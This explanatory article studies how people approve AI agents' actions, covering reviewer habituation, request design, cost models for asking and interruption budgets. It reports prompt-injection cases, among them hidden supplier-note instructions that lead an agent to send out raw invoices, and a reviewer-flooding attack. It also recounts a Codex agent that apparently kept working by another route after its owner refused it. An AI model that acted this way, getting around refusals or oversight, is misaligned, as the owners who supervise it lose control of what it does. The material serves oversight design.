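| Harmful share of flagged sessions | 6.3% | 2.4% |

Users also chose their own mode. Someone working on a production database may prefer manual approval because mistakes there are serious, which would make manual approval look worse than it is. People may also give auto mode longer jobs, where more can go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. And a harmful action in a manual session may have run under one of the user's own allow rules, without anyone reviewing it. A large increase in serious harm under auto mode would probably have been visible, which is reassuring, but the comparison doesn't establish that switching modes prevents harm.

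### Habituation

Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequences. By the fortieth copy command, the owner approves the request without reading it. This habit is reasonable while approving is always the right answer, but it can lead the owner to approve a deletion they should have checked.

Designers of browsers and phones ran into this problem long before agents existed. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) reviews some of the research on it. Böhme and Köpsell (2010) found that people accept consent dialogs out of habit when the dialogs resemble familiar boilerplate. Felt and colleagues (2012) found that few Android users paid attention to the permissions listed when they installed an app, and few understood them. But Akhawe and Felt (2013) found that how well browser security warnings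 work depends strongly on their design.

According to Wang and colleagues, most users ignored early browser warnings about insecure connections, and some people proposed removing them. Researchers instead simplified the wording, showed the warnings less often and made the safe choice automatic, and more people heeded them. Approval requests from agents are harder to fix this way. A browser warning is at least meant to indicate a problem, but a harness that requires approval for every command mostly interrupts people when nothing is wrong.

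The practitioners whom Salerno and colleagues surveyed described both care and habit:

| What respondents said | Share of 107 |
|---|---|
| They check requests to write, delete or gain privileges more carefully | 76.6% |
| They pay close attention to permissions | 70.1% |
| They check unexpected requests more carefully | 63.6% |
| They read requests carefully | 47.7% |
| They skim requests | 33.6% |
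| They have become less careful over time | 33.6% |
| They approve by default | 20.6% |

One interviewee worried about permissions at first, then found the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". Another approved requests without much thought when rushing. People tend to overrate their own diligence. While 70.1% report paying close attention, the catch rate among Anthropic's testers, who were different people in a different setting, was only 13.6%.

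If respondents do look harder at deletions and at anything unexpected, a harness can use that by making such requests look different from routine ones. It should also be cautious about learning from past answers. Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or a deadline, so a system that predicts the owner's wishes from forty quick clicks could be learning the owner's habit of approving requests rather than what the owner wants.

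Letting people set rules beforehand, while they are fresh, did poorly in an experiment by Yan that Salerno and colleagues describe. Yan had 113 participants supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some left the review to a model, and some wrote rules about which consequences they would accept. The rules blocked less overreach than either alternative. Participants had set most of their rules to "ask", which postponed the decisions until the agent was running, and they then explicitly approved most of the overreaching actions.

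### What a request should show

People can't judge what an approval request leaves out. Wang and colleagues reviewed 21 products and found that the default approval prompts in Manus and ChatGPT Actions give almost no context. Many other products show the raw command on a single line, which helps only users who can read commands. A minority of requests include the most informative displays, such as a comparison of a file before and after an edit.

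Even a complete description of one action may not be enough for a user to judge it. Hossain and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The user has approved the recipient and the tool, and the file name looks ordinary. The request is wrong only because of where the file's contents came from, several steps earlier.

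Hossain and colleagues tested four designs for approval requests on 80 volunteers, 20 per design. Each volunteer approved or denied twelve actions, six legitimate and six that broke the user's instructions. The "consequence" design showed the same facts as the chronological log, but it also quoted the user's original restriction, listed the exact action, and combined the relevant steps into one statement. For example, one statement said that the file came from raw invoice rows and that sending it would transfer those rows to the auditor. The design didn't label the action a violation, and reviewers could open the recorded events behind the statement.

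| Design | Unsafe actions approved | Legitimate actions approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool and arguments added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's instructions and a chronological log added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Adding information produced most of the improvement, 22.5 of the 30.8 points. The benefit of organizing it is less certain. After adjusting for differences between the tasks, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the consequence design cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 points compared with the log, but their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. Reviewers decided about five seconds faster with the consequence design. With either design, they approved 7 out of 30 violations that depended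 on a chain of several steps.

Half of the requests in this experiment were unsafe, so the volunteers had good reason to be suspicious. Even with the barest prompt, they refused 45% of the unsafe actions, compared with 13.6% in Anthropic's study. The people and tasks also differed, but the difference in how common unsafe requests were probably explains part of that gap. If only 10 in 10,000 requests were unsafe and the experiment's rates still held, moving from the short description to the consequence design would stop about three more unsafe actions but make people refuse about 580 more legitimate ones. Those rates surely wouldn't hold exactly, but a design that makes people refuse more often can look better in an experiment where half the requests are unsafe than it would at work.

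For the deletion of db-1, a fuller request might look like this:

```
Delete server db-1 (ID 4471)

You asked for:  "move the shop's database to a larger server
                and shut down the old one"
Effect:         Erases db-1 and its disk. The new server has
                every order on db-1 (compared at 07:58).
Untouched:      The leftover server with earlier orders
Undo:           Impossible once the server is gone
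Alternatives:   Keep db-1 for another week, or save a copy
                of its disk before deleting it

[Delete]  [Keep for a week]  [Copy, then delete]
[Don't delete]  [Don't delete any server]
```

The harness should describe the effect based on its own comparison of the databases, because an agent that has mistaken one server for another will repeat that mistake in its description.

The experiment supports showing the exact target, the original instruction and the combined effect. Hossain and colleagues did not test the lines about undoing the action and about alternatives, and the evidence for these comes mainly from practitioners' reports. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 69.2% were less likely to grant a request to delete files, and 23.4% would never grant a deletion. But people don't treat all deletions alike, and one interviewee relied on backups and version control to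 make mistakes recoverable. Salerno and colleagues therefore suggest that a request should state whether and how the user can reverse the action, with stronger warnings if the user can't. Listing an alternative also gives an owner who is unsure about deleting a server a better option than yes or no.

The last two buttons deal with how much a refusal covers. After an interviewee using Codex refused several requests, the agent stopped asking but kept working, apparently by another route, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether that route respected the refusals. If the owner refuses to delete db-1 because the timing is bad, the agent can reasonably look for something else to do. But if the owner wants no servers deleted at all, a script that deletes them through another tool would violate that decision. Salerno and colleagues recommend letting users refuse either a single action or an entire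 approach. The harness then has to store the broader refusal as a rule and check later calls against it.

Nobody will read forty full approval requests, which would take 22 minutes at 33 seconds each, so a harness should reserve the full version for the few actions that need it.

### When the agent recommends an answer

Approval requests often include the agent's reason for an action, and a good argument can persuade even an expert. In October 2026 Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin published an Anthropic experiment on this, *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls*. According to Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, 50 analysts used Claude Code to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand an advisory program. They made four choices about method, each between two reasonable options. The researchers had secretly told each agent to favor one option, picked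 at random, and to argue for it without distorting the data.

The analysts chose the agent's option 86% of the time, compared with about 50% expected if the agent had no influence. Those who had stated a preference before the agent made its case switched 60% of the time when it disagreed with them and 6% when it agreed. Afterwards, 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one explanation of their choices, but only 15% mentioned where the arguments came from.

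None of these analysts approved a dangerous action, and following a sound argument for a reasonable option is not a failure of judgment. The result applies to requests with more than one acceptable answer, such as whether to delete db-1 today or keep it for a week. If the agent writes "I recommend deleting it now", that recommendation may largely determine the owner's answer. Asking for the owner's view first would help only partly, given how many analysts switched. A harness can at least present the alternatives neutrally and leave the agent's recommendation out of the request unless the owner asks for it.

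The agent had less influence on the final recommendation. When it favored expanding the program to all farms, 54% of analysts recommended that, compared with 36% otherwise. TecnoAndroid's *Studio Anthropic* reports that this effect was not statistically significant in the main analysis (p = 0.069). The researchers say this is because the decision depended more on the numbers and on a set threshold for success. That is a reason to put checkable facts in a request, such as the result of comparing the two databases.

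However, those facts have to be right. TecnoAndroid also describes five experiments by Quattrociocchi, Marcoccia and Capraro, in which 3,132 people answered difficult questions after an AI gave them deliberately wrong suggestions. Their accuracy fell to about a third of what it was without AI, while their confidence nearly doubled. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that their design carries the same danger, because a confident but incorrect statement of the consequence could make a reviewer less careful. They have not yet tested whether people would notice an incorrect statement.

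### Whether a classifier can replace the person

The results so far are hard to reconcile with the way most products use people. Wang and colleagues nonetheless argue that human participation in agents' security decisions is indispensable, for five reasons:

1. A model that checks actions against the user's instructions inherits whatever is vague in them.
2. Some of the missing information exists only in the user's head, so a better model can't supply it.
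3. An attacker who can manipulate the agent may be able to manipulate a model that guards it.
4. A person who states a rule or approves an action expresses intent directly, which is more reliable than having a model infer it.
5. Companies that build agents have independently chosen to rely on people.

The points about vague instructions and missing information are sound. Anyone can recognize a clearly dangerous command without knowing what the user privately wants, so the 89% shows little about cases where that knowledge matters. Most of auto mode's known misses are such cases, where it was wrong about what the user had agreed to. No classifier can determine whether the shop's owner still needs the orders on the leftover server if the owner has never mentioned them. This is a reason to ask the owner about the server, but not to make the owner screen forty commands.

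Attacks can also get past auto mode's classifier. In Apollo Research's tests with synthetic attacks, it missed 12% at first and 7% after Anthropic strengthened it. People can be manipulated too. Hossain and colleagues cite Li and colleagues (2026), who found that people rarely notice when a compromised agent deceives them. Willison describes an attack that might get past both the classifier and a human reviewer. A software package includes instructions to download some model files before running the tests, using a tool that is malicious. The download command looks like routine setup, and nothing in its text shows what the tool will do.

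The claim that people express their intent directly is much weaker for approvals. Wang and colleagues rate runtime approval as a strong security guarantee that places a high burden on the user. In Anthropic's test, 910 of 1,053 people approved a clearly dangerous command, and those approvals don't seem to express an intention to run it. Rules written in advance express intent more directly, and software can enforce them exactly. But people write rules that are too broad, and Yan's participants mostly set theirs to "ask".

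The appeal to industry practice is now the most outdated argument. It rests partly on Wang and colleagues' finding that no products had intent anchoring, and auto mode is a counterexample. Under what Anthropic describes as "user intent rules", the classifier checks whether the user authorized an action, a stricter test than whether the action relates to the user's goal. *Anthropic Unveils 'Auto Mode' for Claude Code* dates the release to March 24, 2026, shortly before the survey's April cut-off.

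The omission might be excused because Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* introduced the feature as a research preview for one subscription plan, and because the classifier combines the intent check with fixed rules about what to block. Still, by Wang and colleagues' own definition, the count should have been at least one. They also state that no deployed system trusts a model alone to decide whether an action is safe, but when auto mode's classifier allows a shell command, the command runs without review. Auto mode's wide use doesn't prove that it is safe, just as the earlier popularity of approval prompts didn't prove that they worked.

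Hossain and colleagues suggest a more promising way to divide the work between people and software. The software behind their consequence design records where each file's contents came from, compares every consequential action with the user's restrictions, and labels it allowed, violation or unknown. In a separate test without people, they used it to block both violations and unknowns. The number of attacks in which an agent carried out unsafe actions fell from 52 to 6 out of 120 for one agent and from 58 to 7 for another, but each agent also completed 4 fewer of its 120 legitimate runs. With complete records, the software caught 89.2% of violations overall and 86.2% of those that built up over several steps. When some records were missing, it caught only 63.8% of the multi-step violations.

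They propose sending the unknowns to a person instead of blocking them, with a statement of what evidence is missing. In the database move, the software could let the copy commands run and block an attempt to send the order history to a stranger. The owner would get a request only about the leftover server, because no record shows whether its orders exist anywhere else. This is also the only point in the job where the owner knows more than the software. People might catch more if they received only a few requests of this kind, but neither Anthropic nor Hossain and colleagues have tested that.

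### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European law will require human oversight of some systems, whatever a classifier can do. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers high-risk systems, which include those used to screen job applicants or assess people's creditworthiness. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine suggests. A separate article requires organizations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

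These duties were due to apply from August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). An agent that moves a shop's database would not normally count as high-risk, but one that rejects job applications on an employer's recruitment site probably would.

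Article 14 doesn't require a person to approve every action, and it sets no minimum share of errors that a reviewer must catch. An employer could satisfy its wording with a recruiter who clicks "approve" on every rejection the agent proposes. To test whether the recruiter is actually checking, the employer could use Anthropic's method of occasionally adding a plainly wrong rejection to the queue, without letting it take effect, and counting how many the recruiter catches.

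## Calculating when a question is worth its cost

Asking the owner before deleting db-1 takes their attention, and it prevents harm only if the answer changes what the agent does. A developer can weigh that attention against the loss that asking prevents on average. *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) set out this method for LookOut, a Microsoft program that read a user's email and offered to schedule meetings.

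LookOut estimated from a message's text how likely the user was to want an appointment. It could then do nothing, ask, or open the calendar and fill in the details. Horvitz assigns each outcome a utility, a number from 0 to 1 for how good it is for the user. The program picks the option with the highest expected utility, which is the average of its outcomes weighted by their probabilities. With invented utilities, and q as the probability that the user wants the appointment, the options compare like this:

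| Option | Utility if wanted | Utility if unwanted | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 − 0.6q |
| Ask | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.8 + 0.1q |
| Act | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 + 0.8q |

Asking is as good as doing nothing at q = 0.2/0.7, or about 29%, and as good as acting at q = 0.6/0.7, or about 86%, so LookOut should ask only between those two values. The thresholds also depend on the situation. An unwanted calendar window is more annoying to someone deep in other work, so LookOut should require a higher q before it opens one.

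### The ask-or-act threshold

The shop's agent already has a job to do, so it usually chooses between acting and asking. Let p be the chance that an action is unwanted, H the harm if an unwanted action runs, c the loss from interrupting the reviewer, and d the fraction of unwanted actions the reviewer catches.

```
Act without asking:   expected loss = p × H
Ask first:            expected loss = c + p × (1 − d) × H
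Saving from asking:   p × d × H − c
```

Asking pays when p × d × H is greater than c, so the threshold is p = c/(dH).

In an invented example, an unwanted deletion would cost the shop $10,000 and a question takes $2 worth of the owner's attention. If the owner catches 90% of mistakes, the threshold is 2/9,000, or about 0.02%. If the owner catches only 13.6%, the rate in Anthropic's test with paid testers, the threshold is 2/1,360, or about 0.15%. An owner guarding real orders would probably catch more than the testers did.

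| Chance the deletion is unwanted | Net value of asking, d = 0.9 | Net value of asking, d = 0.136 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | −$1.10 | −$1.86 |
| 0.1% | $7.00 | −$0.64 |
| 1% | $88.00 | $11.60 |

The size of the harm usually matters more than the catch rate because it varies so much more. If a failed copy command costs $5 to repeat, the threshold is 44% even with the attentive owner. With the inattentive owner, the threshold is above 100%, so asking is never worthwhile.

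This rule compares asking only with acting, and sometimes the agent should do neither. Suppose deleting db-1 saves $40 in hosting and there is a 1% chance that the deletion is unwanted:

| Option | Expected gain |
|---|---|
| Leave db-1 running | $0 |
| Delete without asking | 0.99 × $40 − 0.01 × $10,000 = −$60.40 |
| Ask first, d = 0.9 | $39.60 − $10 − $2 = $27.60 |
| Ask first, d = 0.136 | $39.60 − $86.40 − $2 = −$48.80 |

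If the owner is attentive, asking is the best option. If the owner catches as little as the testers did, leaving the server alone is best, followed by asking, then deleting without asking. A harness shouldn't assume that an action is safe enough to propose just because the owner has to approve it.

### Counting wrongly refused actions

Reviewers also refuse some actions they would have wanted. If w is the share of wanted actions that they refuse and B is the loss from each such refusal, asking is worthwhile when p × d × H is greater than c + (1 − p) × w × B. The threshold becomes p = (c + wB)/(dH + wB).

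The approval designs that Hossain and colleagues tested supply measured values for d and w. In this calculation, a wrongly refused deletion costs the $40 in hosting, and the other amounts are as before:

| Approval request | Catch rate | Wanted actions refused | Threshold without refusals | Threshold with refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 45.0% | 8.3% | 0.044% | 0.118% |
| Organized around the consequence | 75.8% | 14.2% | 0.026% | 0.101% |

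The fuller request still has the lower threshold, but counting refusals makes its advantage much smaller. Both rates would probably be lower in ordinary work, where few requests are unsafe.

### The value of a clarifying question

The value of a question is how much the answer improves the expected result, minus the cost of asking. If the agent would do the same thing whatever the owner replied, the question has no value.

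Suppose the agent thinks there is an 80% chance that "the old one" means db-1. Guessing then has an expected loss of 20% of $10,000, or $2,000. A reliable answer to "Which server?" removes that risk, so the question is worth $2,000 before subtracting the cost of asking. If the agent first checks which server the website uses and becomes 99% sure, the same question is worth $100. An approval request reading "Delete the old server?" is worth almost nothing in either case, because the owner would say yes whichever server the agent had picked.

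Owners sometimes tap the wrong answer, so an agent has to decide whether to ask again. *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (2026) models this decision with a person who wants one of two things and answers wrongly 10% of the time. Each question reduces the value of eventual success by 1%, and the agent starts over if the answers disagree. The paper's formula gives an expected value of 0.891 with one question, 0.964 with two and 0.958 with three, so the agent should ask for confirmation once. The model assumes that errors are independent, so it doesn't cover an owner who has mixed up two servers and will confirm the same mistake when asked again.

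### When each question weakens the next

The calculation so far uses a constant catch rate, d, but the refusal rate among Anthropic's testers fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. If d falls with each prompt, a needless question also makes the owner less likely to catch a later mistake.

As a rough illustration, suppose fatigue causes the whole decline and the decline is linear, with each prompt lowering the catch rate by 0.24 percentage points. If the deletion has a 1% chance of being unwanted, each earlier prompt reduces the value of asking about it by 0.0024 × 0.01 × $10,000, or $0.24. Forty prompts about copy commands would lower the owner's catch rate for the deletion from 17% to 7.4%, and the value of asking, before subtracting the $2 cost, from $17 to $7.40.

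The rule for asking then becomes:

```
p × d × H  >  c + the value lost from later questions
```

The hidden cost of each prompt is $0.24 if one risky deletion is still to come, which is small compared with the $2 interruption cost, but it rises to $2.40 if ten are still to come. An agent that works for the same owner all year should therefore ask fewer questions than the simple threshold suggests.

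#### A model of reviewer capacity

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this effect with a guard that gives each proposed action a risk score and sends the riskier ones to a person. The simulated person's reliability depends on how many requests they have already reviewed:

```
reliability = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, requests − capacity))
```

With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches everything in the first 25 requests, half of the dangerous actions after 50 and only a fifth from 65 onward. Turan ran the guard on 125 coding-agent actions, chosen to include many difficult cases, and varied how many it sent for review:

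| Reviewer's capacity | Safest share to send for review | Dangerous actions let through at that share | Let through if the guard sends everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Safety rises and then falls as the guard sends a larger share of actions for review, which Turan describes as an "inverted U". Dangerous actions run without review when the guard sends too few, and a tired reviewer approves them when it sends too many.

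No people took part, so the result describes only a formula for fatigue. Turan states that the inverted U follows directly from the assumed decline and calls for a human study to measure the real one. The real curve is likely to differ, because the simulated reviewer is perfect when fresh and never recovers by resting. Even its lowest catch rate, 20%, is higher than the 17% that Anthropic's testers managed early in a session.

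Turan also simulated an attacker who hides one malicious action among routine ones. When the guard sent 88% of routine actions for review, an attacker needed 50 routine actions to get the malicious one approved 40% of the time. When the guard sent 26%, the attack failed until there were about 100 routine actions, but it was just as effective by about 250. Asking less often about routine work can make flooding the reviewer harder, but an attacker who can generate enough requests can still succeed.

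### Interruption budgets

Putting a dollar value on attention is difficult. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, instead measure it in units of their own. Every optional question costs one unit, plus up to one more for being hard to read and up to one more for being unnecessary:

```
A = sum over questions of [1 + (1 − readability/20) + (1 − value/10)]
U = R − λA
```

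A language model rates each question's readability from 0 to 20 and its value from 0 to 10. A question has high value only if the task needs the answer, the user can supply it, and the agent can't find it in the conversation or look it up. A question rated 16 for readability and 8 for value has a cost of 1 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 1.4 units. If the same question is rated only 1 for value because the agent could have looked up the answer, its cost is 2.1.

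R is the task reward, from 0 to 1, and λ is how much reward the user would give up to avoid one unit of attention cost. U is the resulting utility.

An interruption budget limits how many optional questions an agent can ask during a task. Once the agent reaches the limit, the harness blocks further optional questions and prompts the agent to use its best judgment. Logins and confirmations that the service's rules require don't count toward the limit.

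Zhang and colleagues tested eight models on customer-service tasks in retail, airlines, telecoms and online shopping. Another model played the user and had instructions to reveal its preferences only when asked. Without a budget, the agents earned 49.4 points out of 100 on average. The budgets had these effects:

| Questions allowed | Reduction in attention cost | Reward lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
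|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 7.1 points | 49% |
| 2 | 52% | 4.0 points | 71% |
| 3 | 36% | 2.8 points | 80% |

Averaged over the three budgets, reward fell from 49.4 to 44.7 points and attention cost fell from about 4.4 to 2.1 units. The break-even λ is therefore about 0.047/2.37, or 0.02. A budget is better for someone who would give up more than two points of reward to avoid one unit of attention cost.

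The best question budget depends on how well the model asks. With no limit on questions in the telecom tasks, GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 per session and gained 5.5 points over not asking, while GPT-6 Astra asked 1.6 and gained 31.9. But asking fewer questions isn't always better. Each shopping task withheld about seven requirements, and even agents with no limit found out only 31% of them.

Zhang and colleagues adapted an existing method to have the model estimate each question's value and ask only when the estimate exceeded a threshold. The estimates had no correlation with the judge's ratings, and adding this check lowered reward by 4.5 points with three models under the same budgets. The failure may be specific to their adaptation, but it is a reason for caution about letting a model apply the ask-or-act rule to itself. A simpler check against a saved record of the user's answers worked better,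 reducing the demand on the user's attention by a further 13% with little loss of reward.

Two annotators compared 120 pairs of conversations to test whether the attention cost matches what people find tiring. In the half of the pairs with equal numbers of questions, they judged the higher-cost conversation more tiring 75% of the time, excluding ties. Unnecessary questions explained most of this, while question length mattered little. The evidence is encouraging but limited, because the annotators read transcripts of simulated users and did not answer the questions themselves.

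Question budgets suit questions about preferences, where a wrong guess does little damage, but they are dangerous for irreversible actions. An agent that has used its three questions on server sizes shouldn't then have to guess which server to delete. Approval requests for such actions should not count toward the budget, just as required confirmations didn't in these tests.

### Where to place checks in a long task

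The timing of a question also matters on a long task. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) watched eight people use agents that stopped for review only at the end. When the result was wrong, people usually searched the history for the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid everything from that point.

The researchers turned this pattern into a model that minimizes total time. For each possible checkpoint, it adds the time to confirm the work to the expected time to find, correct and redo any error. It then works backward from the last step to find the fastest schedule of checks. In a ten-step task where each step is 90% reliable, the chance of finishing without an error is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If the agent makes a mistake in the first step, checking after step five instead of at the end reduces the work to redo from ten steps to five.

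Intermediate checks cut the average completion time in their experiment by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 81% of the 48 participants preferred them. The agent was simulated, with planted errors. The checks reduced completion time by about 29% when the error came early and by only 2% when it came in the middle, but increased it by 4.5% when the error came late.

The best number of checks also depends heavily on how reliable each step is. In a simulated 16-step task, the model placed a check after nearly every step when steps were at most 70% reliable, but only one check, at the end, when they were 99% reliable. As agents improve, saving time will become a weaker reason to interrupt people midway through a task.

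This model leaves out harm prevention, which is a separate reason to check. It counts an error as time spent redoing work, but redoing work can't restore a deleted database. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest mandatory checks before high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems. For the database move, that means a check before the deletion, even if waiting until the end would save time under the model.

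### When to stop waiting for an answer

The ask-or-act rule assumes that someone replies. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes a system whose users often didn't. Around 2000, the researchers' group used Electric Elves, which gave each person a software assistant that rescheduled meetings and ordered lunch. An assistant that asked whether its user would attend a meeting and then waited for an answer could keep everyone else waiting, but one that decided for itself might get the answer wrong.

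Their solution was to plan a sequence of moves, which they call a transfer-of-control strategy. The assistant can decide for itself (A), hand the decision to the human (H), or change the arrangements to buy time (D), for example by delaying the meeting. In the strategy ADH, it first tries to decide, then delays the meeting if it can't, and finally asks the human. The software compares the expected results of different sequences, including the chance that nobody answers and the harm a delay would do to other people.

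Suppose that during the database move, the agent has closed the shop to new orders and finds that the two databases differ by three orders. It asks the owner whether those orders were only tests. The closed shop loses $20 an hour and keeping db-1 for another night costs $5, so waiting fifteen minutes costs as much as postponing the move. Unless the owner is likely to answer within minutes, the agent should reopen the shop on db-1 and ask again in the morning. This is an HDH strategy, and the prices are invented.

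The agent should never move on to A for the deletion just because the owner is asleep. Scerri and colleagues added constraints that could forbid an assistant from taking particular actions, because they found that users sometimes wanted to guarantee that a decision came to them. The shop's owner could use such a constraint to forbid any deletion without an answer.

### How many agents one person can supervise

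An owner with several agents has to divide attention among them. Robotics researchers have a measure for this called fan-out, which Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* defines as the number of robots one person can operate at once. It depends on interaction time (IT), how long the person spends on a robot each time it needs attention, and neglect time (NT), how long the robot can then work alone. Olsen and Goodrich's *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* uses neglect time to measure a robot's autonomy.

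While one robot works alone, the person can attend to NT/IT others. Counting the first robot as well gives:

```
fan-out = NT/IT + 1
```

If each agent works for 20 minutes between requests and each request takes two minutes, one person can keep 20/2 + 1 = 11 agents running. That person would have no free time and would answer 30 requests an hour, reaching 50 in 100 minutes. By that point in a session, Anthropic's testers were catching only about 5% of dangerous commands. Fan-out is the number of agents a person can keep busy, which may be far more than the person can supervise well. A harness could raise its fan-out by dropping useful checks, because that lengthens neglect time, the time an agent works between requests.

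Researchers also disagree about whether the formula is too optimistic. In simulations reported in *Scheduling for Humans and Team Size Issues in Multirobot Supervisory Control*, one person could always manage at least as many robots as fan-out predicts. Perkins, Johnson and colleagues (2025) found in a study, *Fan-Out Revisited*, that the two most common models overestimate this number. They argue that neglect time mixes up how long a robot can work alone with how long its operator thinks it can. Agents that request help when they need it probably reduce this problem, but several may ask at once, and then some have to wait.

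### Where the calculation fails

The least reliable input is p. With the attentive owner, the threshold for the deletion was about 0.02%, and nobody can estimate a chance that small by looking at one command. An agent would need about 13,500 similar deletions in a row without a mistake to show with 95% confidence that its error rate was below the threshold. An attacker can also make a malicious action look routine, so the agent may give its lowest estimates of p to the most dangerous actions.

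Even what counts as a mistake can be unclear. Turan had a language model label the 125 actions while playing three reviewers with different attitudes to risk. The cautious reviewer considered 45 of them safe, and the pragmatic one 87. Real owners also differ in how much risk they accept.

The calculation is therefore more useful for comparing broad types of action than for setting an exact cutoff. A failed copy costs a few dollars and a wrong deletion may cost thousands, so the harness can let copies run and always ask about deletions, without knowing p precisely for either.

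Harm to third parties is easy to leave out of H. Suppose a mistake costs the shop $10,000 but also exposes the addresses of 5,000 customers, at an invented cost of $20 each. Including the customers' losses raises H to $110,000 and lowers the threshold for asking, at the 13.6% catch rate, from 0.15% to about 0.013%. A harness that counts only its user's losses will ask too rarely. Even when H includes their losses, the customers haven't agreed to accept a risk to save the owner a $2 interruption, and the owner who answers has less reason to be careful on their behalf.

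The rule is based on average losses, so it handles rare catastrophic ones poorly. Suppose a nightly job has a 0.01% chance of causing a $200,000 loss that would close the shop. The expected loss is $20 a night, so at a catch rate of 13.6%, asking saves $2.72 and costs $2, which barely justifies the question. Over ten years, though, asking every night would lower the shop's chance of closing only from about 31% to 27%, even if the owner never became less attentive. The owner would have spent $7,300 worth of attention on 3,650 questions and still face most of the risk. A backup that the agent can't delete would protect the shop far better.

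## What waiting and asking do to an agent's usefulness

A question may take the owner ten seconds to answer, but it can hold up the job for hours if the agent sits idle until the owner sees it. When the agent stops completely each time, the delays add up like this:

```
elapsed time = work time + number of stops × response delay
```

If an agent stops six times during two hours of work to ask its owner a question, and each answer takes ten minutes, the job takes three hours. If the owner is at the screen and answers each question in ten seconds, it takes two hours and one minute.

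Waiting overnight for one answer can take longer than all the other delays combined. Suppose the job starts at 22:00 with its six stops evenly spaced, and the owner goes to bed at 23:00. The agent gets two answers, asks its third question at 23:11 and waits until the owner gets up at 07:00. It finishes at about 08:40, more than ten and a half hours after it started.

A few slow answers can make the average delay much longer than the usual one. If 95% of answers take ten minutes and 5% take eight hours, the average delay is 33.5 minutes, and a job that stops six times for an answer has about a 26% chance of at least one eight-hour wait.

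The agent can reduce the delay by asking several questions at once. Bundling six questions into two messages cuts the three-hour job to two hours and twenty minutes. The agent can also keep working on whatever doesn't depend on the answer. In the database move, the copying runs from 16:40 to 17:30 whichever server the owner wants to delete, so a question sent at 16:45 adds no delay if the owner answers before the copying ends.

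*Reality Is the Final Verifier* (2026), a paper on agents in software engineering, recommends that when nobody can answer, the agent take only reversible actions and hold irreversible ones for explicit approval. The shop's agent could then finish copying overnight and leave both old servers running, so waiting for an answer would cost only some extra hosting.

### How much people let agents do alone

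The most detailed public figures on how people supervise agents come from the study Anthropic published in February 2026. The researchers could follow jobs from start to finish in Claude Code sessions, but these covered only one product. They also sampled 998,481 tool calls from the company's public API, which other companies' software uses to access its models. This sample included many more kinds of agent, but the researchers could examine only one action at a time. Claude classified the records because privacy constraints kept the researchers from reading them.

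A Claude Code turn runs from when it starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, but the 99.9th percentile rose from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell somewhat. It rose smoothly rather than jumping with each new model, so Anthropic infers that existing models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Turn length is only a rough measure of autonomy, since a faster model can do the same work in a shorter turn.

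People supervised the agent differently as they gained experience:

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions in which the agent runs without any manual approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns that the user interrupts | About 5% | About 9% |

These two trends are compatible. Someone who approves each command can refuse a bad one and so rarely needs to interrupt, while someone who lets the agent run has to interrupt to correct it. Experienced users seem to be moving from approving each command (in the loop) to supervising the agent and stepping in when needed (on the loop). They may also give the agent harder tasks, which need more correction.

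Anthropic plausibly interprets the interruptions as a sign of active monitoring, but the interruptions don't show whether users notice dangerous actions in time. The comparison also involves different people. The auto-approval figures cover only accounts opened after September 19, 2025, so anyone who had reached 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have been more willing to trust the agent from the start.

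Agents also stop to ask questions of their own, and turning off approval requests doesn't prevent this. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it.

In the API sample, 80% of tool calls came from agents that appeared to have at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. About 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Anthropic treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds because Claude sometimes detected a person where there was none. Involvement was lower for complex goals (67% of calls) than for the simplest ones (87%).

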